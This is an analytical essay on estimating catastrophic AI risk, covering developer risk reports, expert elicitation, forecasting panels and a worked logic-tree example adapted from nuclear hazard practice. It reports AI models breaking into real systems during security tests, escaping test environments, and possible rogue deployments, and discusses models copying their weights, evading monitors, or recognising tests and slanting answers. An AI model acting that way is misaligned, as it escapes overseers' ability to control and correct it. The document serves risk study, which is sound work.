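Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what the developer will do when a model reaches certain capabilities, and system cards, which report test results for a new model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the thresholds in these frameworks measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. One common test is whether a model would give "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that such phrases identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

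Anthropic also rates the risk itself. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. A trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low" (Constantin, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

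Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) applies to the models the company had on July 15. It covers misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It defines the outcome for misalignment as a model tampering with an organization's systems or decisions "in a way that raises the risk of future significantly harmful outcomes". This definition sets no time period and no minimum number of deaths.

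Anthropic's argument about misalignment risk resembles a probability calculation in words instead of numbers. According to the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause harm, including sabotaging safety research and copying itself to outside computers, and then breaks the risk into factors. The chance that models have some known misalignment is high, because staff have seen examples, but Anthropic judges the expected harm to be low and thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

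Words like these are hard to combine. Suppose a risk is the product of three factors, each of them "low". If "low" means 1 in 10, the risk is 1 in 1,000, but if it means 1 in 100, the risk is 1 in a million.

The ratings also depend on safeguards that may not always be running. Constantin reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Cyberattacks have no rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), although cybersecurity prompted many of the report's changes.

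Another blogger, thezvi, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic considers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk they add, given that other developers exist. Anyone comparing developers would have to keep the two measures separate. If several companies could each cause the same catastrophe, each might truthfully report a small marginal risk even though the total risk was large.

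A developer can rate its current models as low risk and still worry much more about future ones. The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026) quotes the warning in its headline from the company's prospectus for selling shares. An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. That figure is a personal view about AI in general, not the company's estimate for a particular model.

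METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" rating it gave the risk from automated research in February 2026. METR agreed with the August report that the risk was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

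METR had more access for that second review than for its review of the misalignment section. For the second review, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact any of it from the published text, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they saw only the internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Both reviews came out more than two months after the August report, so they were closer to late-stage review than to participatory review.

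### Steps that are hard to undo

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market. Withdrawal stops users from doing more harm with that model, but it does not undo the harm they have already done.

Nobody can withdraw a model after its developer has released the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can copy them, run them privately and remove safeguards. Publishing a method for training more dangerous models is also hard to reverse, because competitors will still know the method.

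A developer can also lose control of a model without releasing it. Anthropic's August report has a separate argument about "irreversible threats" from using models inside the company. The two main ones are a model copying its own weights to outside computers and a model running undetected on the company's systems. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably stop either before it caused a catastrophe. Developers who want a risk estimate before an irreversible step may therefore need it before they start using a new model internally, which can be well before public release.

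### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organizers show them the group's answers and reasons, and they can revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for prominent people to dominate, but it also means nobody has to defend an estimate in person.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organizations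 took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity, with the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030.

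| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%, and all 24 were still at least 5% with precautions. Environmental harm and inequality were among the five that remained above 10%, which suggests that the definition of catastrophe extends well beyond sudden disasters.

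Saeri and colleagues did not assess the probability of at least one catastrophe. Their business-as-usual figures imply that it would be 89% or more if the 24 risks were independent, and 21.5% if the smaller risks could only occur together with the largest. The categories clearly overlap, since an attack with an AI-designed bioweapon could belong to both of the first two rows.

The panel may also have leaned toward high estimates. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and these experts rated the risks they specialize in. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They also report means, so a minority with very high estimates could raise the result, just as it can raise the mean hazard at a reactor site.

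### A standing panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, uses a narrower definition. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel of 339 experts, who make monthly forecasts. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters considered two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

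| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists argued that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Even the 1% estimate for 2030 is far below the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Much of the difference must come from the definitions of catastrophe, because a tenth of the world's population is about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths.

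Definitions may not explain the whole difference. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a probability of 62%, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. For the experts, that implies a probability of roughly 16% by 2031, which is still lower than the Delphi figure for a much deadlier outcome. This comparison is also uncertain, because the Delphi experts could count gradual damage to democracy or privacy, but the two sets of experts may have held different views.

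The wording of questions matters here, as it did at Livermore. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report because it had incorrectly framed a question about predicting other people's judgments, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Why eight weeks of argument changed little

In 2023 the institute tested whether structured argument could narrow disagreements about AI. It recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were all specialists, recommended by staff of the project's funder and by others in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

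Over eight weeks, participants read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small convergence was unrelated to the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

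Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main reason they disagreed. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could keep operating on their own and resist being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

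Their deeper disagreement was about starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The two groups were much closer on longer-term questions. For a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the gap therefore came from disagreement about how soon AI would do serious harm and whether that harm would amount to an existential catastrophe.

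At the end, the two medians still differed by a factor of about 170, comparable to the worst differences between Livermore and EPRI. This suggests that debate alone may not bring developers to agreement. Livermore's estimates fell sharply after analysts found a mistake in the questions, but the AI participants found no comparable mistake.

The project did not test the SSHAC process, however, because it had no evaluators. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, and they gave their own forecasts throughout, so in SSHAC terms they were proponents of opposing views.

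### Modeling an attack one step at a time

Instead of asking for the probability of a catastrophe directly, Murray and colleagues break an attack into parts that experts can estimate separately. For a type of cyberattack, the expected yearly damage is

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps, such as breaking into a network and then running malicious software on it. Experts estimate each quantity first without AI and then with it.

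Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and each successful attack costs the victim $1 million. One attempt in ten succeeds, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI lets each group make 15 attempts and raises the second step's probability of success to 0.6, the expected damage rises to $225 million. A defender can use the model to see where the increase comes from, and so which step to strengthen.

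The researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to connect the estimates to a particular AI model. They ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI could solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve of how risk changes with capability.

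The organizers collect the experts' answers with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a modified form of Delphi. Experts first estimate alone, then discuss their answers as a group, where superforecasters question their reasons. The experts then revise their estimates, and the organizers combine the revised ones. Each estimate consists of a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies within the range. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

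The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice errors. They secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but few elicitations include even this much of a check.

To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and draws every quantity from that expert's distributions. This avoids mixing one person's view of the attackers with another's view of the defenses. However, the model leaves out the possibility that more criminals will try an attack if AI makes it more likely to succeed. When two factors rise together, the average of their product is higher than the product of their averages, so this omission makes the estimated damage too low. Murray and colleagues also expect their method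 to understate risks dominated by rare, extremely costly events, which they think need separate models.

Jackson and colleagues report that a companion study applied the method to a range of cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk across attack types. In some scenarios attackers gained new abilities, while in others they made more attempts or needed less skill. The team also intends the method to cover biological weapons and loss of control. Both are harder cases, and loss of control has no baseline for comparison because the risk doesn't exist without AI.

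### Language models as stand-in experts

Because suitable experts are scarce, some researchers use language models to simulate them. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) set up panels of five simulated experts with different professional backgrounds, who exchanged reasons through an automated mediator. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since surpassed.

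Lorenz and Fritz first had the models estimate figures that could be checked, the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, and withheld the rate being estimated. The two main models' estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average and correlated strongly with the true rates. The correlation largely disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the estimates depended on prior information about the agents.

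They then compared the simulated panels with human ones. One set of human answers came from a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), in which two panels estimated how much AI would help someone develop malware. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the human panels by 5.0 points, and Claude's differed from the same human panel by 12.8. The agreement between simulated and human panels is encouraging, but it can't show that any of the panels was right.

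The simulated and human estimates differed more where the human experts were less certain. For the contribution of ice sheets to sea level in 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels gave about 65 mm, while the human experts gave 120 mm. In a ransomware study, most of the simulated experts started from $165,000 instead of $550,000 because the briefing did not make clear whether to include victims who refuse to pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Because simulated panels are easy to rerun, they could also help a human panel by exposing ambiguous questions before the experts meet.

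The simulated experts' uncertainty ranges were much less reliable, containing the true benchmark result only 39% to 80% of the time. Discussion also created agreement without adding information. In the ransomware study, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before the mediator's feedback and 0.5 afterwards. Versions of the same character running on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards. Five characters running on one model therefore provide closer to one independent opinion than five.

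Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic concern that these estimators are the same kind of system as those whose risk they estimate. An estimator might share the blind spots of the model it assesses. A sufficiently capable one might also recognize the purpose of the exercise and slant its answers.

### Links to nuclear practice

This work borrows from nuclear safety, but not much from the SSHAC process. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which broke rare accidents into events whose probabilities analysts could estimate. Murray and colleagues cite the nuclear industry's use of expert elicitation as a precedent for their own. But none of the elicitations described above has a separate group of evaluators who judge the competing models and take ownership of a single distribution, as a SSHAC study does. In the Delphi study and the forecasting panel,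 every participant's estimate counts toward the result, whether or not the participant could defend it if challenged. IDEA adds discussion, but the experts still give their own estimates, which get equal weight.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* is closer to a joint evaluation. It assessed the risk of misalignment in AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The four rivals were willing to give the same outside evaluator access, which pooling their estimates would probably require.

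### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

Seismologists can count small earthquakes and extrapolate from them, but no AI catastrophe of the kind these studies consider has happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Critics can reasonably object that a probability based on so little evidence is an opinion expressed as a number, and that a government that bases policy on it is choosing whose opinion to believe. The gap between 0.12% and 20% supports this objection. Jackson and colleagues accept that a risk model can't be validated without comparing it with outcomes, and that these models are meant to prevent the outcomes that would test them.

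One reply is that developers have to decide anyway, and a verbal rating implies a probability. If one company uses "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another uses it to mean 1 in 100,000, readers can't see the disagreement unless both give numbers. Murray and colleagues add that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply cybercrime losses by ten and losses stay flat, the modelers have to explain why. This is a good reason to state numbers, but it doesn't show that they can be trusted. A government could also avoid relying on them by requiring certain safeguards whatever the estimated risk.

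Some decisions need only rough numbers. Several skeptics in the 2023 debate considered even a 1% risk high, and one participant thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Two risk models may also disagree about the total damage but agree on which precaution would reduce it most. Analysts can test how much the answer changes when they vary an uncertain input, and concentrate their research on the inputs that affect it most.

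These replies work best for cyberattacks, where researchers can check parts of a model against incident records and experiments. They are weaker for loss of control, where most of the inputs are judgments, and weakest when a developer wants to show that a risk is acceptably small. Aviation regulators, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and no AI estimate comes close to supporting such a claim.

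Missing scenarios make the problem worse. At a workshop Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants thought that many current models give a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only a fraction of the ways things could go wrong. If the estimates for the covered scenarios are sound, a high total is therefore a much stronger reason to stop than a low total is to go ahead.

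## Applying ranges and weights to AI developers' estimates

To use the SSHAC process, rival AI developers would have to give up control of the final number. Each would act as a proponent and defend its own model of how a catastrophe could happen. Separate evaluators would question the developers, build the logic tree and choose the weights.

### One question for every developer

Developers can give different estimates without disagreeing. If one company puts the risk from its own model at 0.1% and another puts the risk from its own at 10%, both may be right. Livermore and EPRI, by contrast, studied the same reactor sites. Before giving numbers, developers would have to agree on one step, one outcome and one period.

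*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a suitable step, in which a company delegates parts of its AI research to an AI agent and gives it permissions like an employee's. The agent could influence how the company trains later models, so the damage might outlast the agent's access. For the outcome, the developers could use the thresholds in SB 53, a California law. As Jackson and colleagues summarize it, the law requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

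The question could then be: if a named company gives a particular model these permissions, with a stated set of safeguards, what is the probability that this leads to such an event within two years?

Staff at an AI company may disagree about the risk. CBS News reports that the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% gave that estimate after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. Evaluators should therefore hear from staff who disagree with their employer's official estimate.

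### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Developers A, B and C put the probability of the defined catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. When the evaluators question them, it turns out that all three have the same chain of events in mind:

- **Undetected dangerous behavior:** the model tends to take seriously harmful actions, although tests before the step found nothing.
- **Failed containment:** monitoring and access controls do not stop the model in time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a similar state, in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to a company's systems soon enough to prevent serious harm.
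- **Escalation:** the failure leads to the defined catastrophe within two years.

Each probability assumes that the earlier events in the chain have happened, so the probability of the catastrophe is the product of all three.

| Developer | Undetected dangerous behavior | Failed containment | Escalation | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1% |
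| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |

A and B disagree only about whether the tests would miss dangerous behavior, which no one could tell from their final estimates.

The evaluators examine the reasons for each value and find them all defensible. For undetected dangerous behavior, they weight the values 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5 at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, respectively. For failed containment, they weight 0.1 at 0.7 and 0.4 at 0.3. For escalation, they accept the single value 0.5. The resulting tree has six branches, three of which combine values that no developer proposed together.

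| Undetected dangerous behavior | Failed containment | Catastrophe | Weight | Contribution to the mean, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.4% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The mean is 2.2%. If the weights are probabilities, the mean is the evaluators' overall probability of the catastrophe, and a decision maker who has to compare the step's risk with a fixed limit should use it.

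The median is 1%. It shows roughly where the middle of the evaluators' opinion lies, but it is a poor basis for accepting a risk because it would still be 1% if the worst branch were 50% instead of 10%.

That worst branch has only 9% of the weight but contributes 40% of the mean. A decision maker who wants a better estimate should therefore first check whether tests could miss this much dangerous behavior, and whether containment would then fail so often.

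Averaging the developers' three final estimates gives 3.7%. This is quick, but it weights every developer equally, however good its evidence, and it hides which part of the chain the developers disagree about.

### When the pessimistic values go together

The six-branch tree treats the two uncertainties as independent, so learning that 0.5 was the right value for undetected dangerous behavior would not change the evaluators' minds about containment. Independence is doubtful, because a model that can hide dangerous behavior from tests may also be able to hide it from monitors. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, though AI capabilities tend to rise together. For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

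Suppose the evaluators decide that the values go together as the developers proposed: 0.02 with 0.1, 0.2 with 0.1, and 0.5 with 0.4. The tree then has only three branches, and the mean is

0.3 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.4%.

This is about half as much again as before, although every value has kept its weight. The increase comes from the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

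E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Here X is the probability of undetected dangerous behavior, Y is the probability of failed containment, and E is the weighted average. The covariance is 0.024, and multiplying it by 0.5 for escalation adds 1.2 percentage points to the mean. The median is still 1%, but the 85th percentile rises from 4% to 10%.

The linked tree also explains most of the gap between 2.2% and 3.7%. Averaging the final estimates keeps each developer's values together, as the linked tree does. The only difference is that averaging gives each developer a weight of one-third. Most of the gap therefore depends on whether it makes sense to combine A's view of the tests with C's view of containment.

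Links like this are easy to miss. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook them. Checking every pair of uncertain quantities for links also becomes laborious as a tree grows, since five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45.

### What could take the place of an earthquake catalog

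The NRC says its guidelines can be used for natural hazards other than earthquakes. Seismologists can check their weights against earthquake catalogs, recordings of shaking and the physical properties of rock. But AI evaluators would have only partial substitutes for this evidence, and those get weaker further along the chain.

| Probability | Closest seismic counterpart | AI evidence | Main weakness |
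|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected dangerous behavior | Earthquake catalogs | Behavioral tests, reviews of past activity, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave | Models may behave differently when they recognize a test |
| Failed containment | Recordings of shaking | Security incidents, break-out exercises, tests of monitoring | Models and safeguards change quickly |
| Escalation | Traces of large prehistoric earthquakes | Records of cyberattacks, simulations, step-by-step risk models | No comparable catastrophe has happened |

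**Undetected dangerous behavior.** How much a clean test result is worth depends on how many dangerous models the tests would catch. Suppose A and B both think that one in four models of this kind is dangerous, that the tests never raise a false alarm, and that they found nothing this time. If the tests catch 94% of dangerous models, the remaining probability is

(0.25 × 0.06)/(0.25 × 0.06 + 0.75) = 0.02.

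If they catch only 25%, it is 0.2. A and B could therefore agree about everything except the quality of the tests.

Researchers can partly measure that quality by training models to misbehave and counting how many the tests catch. Anthropic uses its experience with such models as part of its case that its own models are unlikely to have serious hidden misalignment. But it acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* argues that tests are becoming less able to distinguish a misaligned agent from an aligned one. If so, B's 0.2 deserves more weight than A's 0.02, and results from deliberately trained models may make the tests look better than they are.

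*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) offers a way to organize the evidence. It divides loss of control into misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, and breaks these into 13 measurable aspects. Evaluators would still have to turn the measurements into probabilities, with no past catastrophe to calibrate those probabilities against.

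Incidents provide some direct evidence about failed containment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI had already disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

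Turning such incidents into a rate is difficult. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one per 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set that the scan had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is one per 120 million, which makes the models look about 2,500 times safer. But Anthropic had widened the search to include many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. AI evaluators would need to measure how often a model had a real opportunity to cause harm, much as seismologists know how many years and how large an area an earthquake catalog covers.

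Claude itself reviewed those 9.2 million transcripts, so any blind spot it shares with the models under review could have hidden further incidents.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the four companies it studied could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet make them very hard to stop, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

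The best evidence on escalation is about cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study to Murray and colleagues' method, takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, and bases its estimates of the risk without AI partly on past cases. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no equivalent catalog.

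The lack of catastrophes so far is also evidence. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on that risk. Suppose companies had already taken 30 steps comparable to the one in the example, and no catastrophe had followed within two years of any of them. The chance of this record is 97% if each step has a risk of 0.1%, 74% if the risk is 1%, and 4% if it is 10%. In the three-branch tree, applying Bayes' theorem would cut the weight of the 10% branch from 0.3 to 0.02 and the mean from 3.4% to about 0.75%.

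That would be a large improvement only if the 30 earlier steps were comparable. A region's earthquake rate changes little over a few decades, but a new AI model may be able to do things that none of its predecessors could.

The developers' agreement on 0.5 should therefore worry the evaluators. If the developers had little evidence and instead gave equal weights to 0.1 and 0.9, the mean would not change, but the six-branch tree's range would widen from 0.1–10% to 0.02–18%.

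Physical laws give AI developers the least help in limiting their estimates. Rock can transmit only so much shaking, which gives seismologists an upper limit even when they have no recordings. Touzet and colleagues explain that AI developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because training produces it by fitting enormous numbers of values to data. A developer can impose some limits, for example by running a model on computers with no network connection. But these limits apply only to that setup, and Anthropic's incidents show that the people running a setup can be wrong about it.

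### Counting shared evidence once

Developers also rely on much of the same evidence. They may use the same benchmarks, read the same research and hire the same outside testers. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one supplier. A fault in a shared supplier's tests could mislead several developers at once.

Evaluators would therefore have to trace each value to its source. In the example, two of the three developers put the probability of failed containment at 0.1. If both took it from the same study, B's agreement adds nothing to A's evidence. An evaluator who gave 0.1 a weight of about 0.7 because two-thirds of the developers use it would be counting developers instead of assessing the evidence for the value.

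### Estimates that depend on safeguards

Developers act on risk estimates and can change the risk by doing so, whereas a hazard estimate has no effect on earthquakes. The risk may fall well below an estimate of 10% if developers respond by adding safeguards, or rise well above an estimate of 0.1% if they respond by relaxing their monitoring. Either estimate could still have been reasonable when the evaluators made it.

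Nuclear analysts avoid most of this problem by estimating the shaking separately from the strength of the plant. The AI tree mixes the two because it includes containment, which resembles the strength of the plant. Even dangerous behavior is partly under the developer's control, since it depends on training.

Each estimate must therefore be conditional on a stated set of safeguards. Suppose a stronger set reduces the two possible probabilities of failed containment from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.02 and 0.2, and the weights stay the same. The six-branch mean falls from 2.2% to 0.9%, and the three-branch mean from 3.4% to 1.6%. The stronger safeguards remove about 61% of the risk in the six-branch tree but only about 54% in the three-branch tree, where the worst values occur together.

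The safeguards may also fail to be in place. If there is a 90% chance that the company will keep the stronger set running and a 10% chance that it will fall back on the weaker set, the six-branch mean is

0.9 × 0.87% + 0.1 × 2.24% = 1.0%.

Real incidents show how much the conditions matter. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these with an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In all these incidents, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are better evidence about models without those safeguards than about the versions customers use.

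The NRC's warning about unstated assumptions matters even more for AI developers' estimates. Evaluators would have to state which safeguards are running, who can use the model and how long these conditions will last. A change to any of them would require a new estimate.

Evaluators should also estimate the risk if the company does not take the step. If the defined catastrophe has a 1.5% chance of happening anyway, perhaps because a competitor goes ahead, a 2.2% estimate means the step adds about 0.7 percentage points. Evaluators would need to report both figures.

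Nobody can find out whether an estimate of the risk from releasing a model was right if its developer never releases it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its best public one.

### Pathways outside the tree

The example covers only one chain of events. The same step could also lead to a catastrophe if someone stole the model, an employee misused it, or several AI systems interacted in a way that nobody had tested. Changing the weights cannot correct for a missing chain.

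If the omitted pathways have a combined probability u and are independent of the pathway in the tree, which has probability p, the total is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − u).

With u at 1%, C's estimate rises from 10% to 10.9%, while A's rises elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%. A developer that claims the risk is very small therefore needs a much stronger argument that its list of pathways is complete.

One of the main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August report is that its "threat modeling is sufficient". The report assesses deliberately engineered misalignment separately. It is right to address both questions, but a careful search that finds no more pathways may still have missed some that the searchers couldn't imagine.

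Seismologists partly solve this problem by treating whole areas as sources and setting their earthquake rates from catalogs of past earthquakes, so the hazard estimate includes some earthquakes on faults that nobody has found. AI evaluators could add a similar branch for unlisted pathways, but they have no good catalog for setting its probability. They could check what share of past incidents followed a route that the developers' threat models had left out. That share would be only a rough guide, since small incidents may follow different routes from catastrophes.

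Any figure for unlisted pathways would therefore be largely a guess, and evaluators should report it separately from the rest of the tree. Leaving it out amounts to guessing that it is zero.

### Views near zero and near certainty

NRC requires evaluators to exclude indefensible models. Evaluators of AI risk would have to apply that rule to the models of people who think a catastrophe is almost impossible as well as to those of people who think it is almost certain.

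Excluding the high view changes the mean much more than excluding the low one. Giving a 5% weight to a view that the catastrophe has a 95% probability, and reducing the six branches' weights in proportion, raises the mean from 2.2% to 6.9%. Giving the same weight to a view that the probability is one in a million lowers the mean only to 2.1%. The evaluators will therefore be under more pressure to exclude the high view, much as a TFI has more reason to question a high outlier than a low one.

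Some extreme estimates are of the risk from decades of AI development rather than from a single step. If companies take 100 steps like the one in the example, and the same branch of the six-branch tree is right every time, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Someone who expects disaster after decades of AI development might therefore accept 2.2% for a single step. The evaluators should establish which risk a person is estimating before they call that person's view indefensible.

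If the disagreement remains, the evaluators should test the reasons behind each view. To reach 95% on this pathway alone, a proponent would need an average probability of about 0.98 for each of the three events. That is a demanding claim, and the proponent would have to argue that neither the tests nor the containment is likely to work. The proponent could reply that the tree is unfair because a model could make many attempts by many routes and would need to succeed only once. The evaluators would then have to consider a tree with that structure, since rejecting the view for not fitting their own tree would be circular.

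An estimate near zero requires only that one event in the chain be almost impossible. This is easy to defend for a weak model that clearly lacks the necessary skills. It is harder to defend for a model with an employee's permissions, and a record without catastrophes is not enough. If the risk were 9% per step, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 30 comparable steps, so a record of that length is far too short to show that the risk is one in a million.

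Neither developers nor their critics should decide which views are indefensible. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". As Anthropic's chief executive, he would be a proponent in a SSHAC study, so he could argue this but not exclude anyone. If a belief is self-fulfilling, that may be a good reason not to spread it, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. Similarly, a critic's claim that a company wants a low estimate doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

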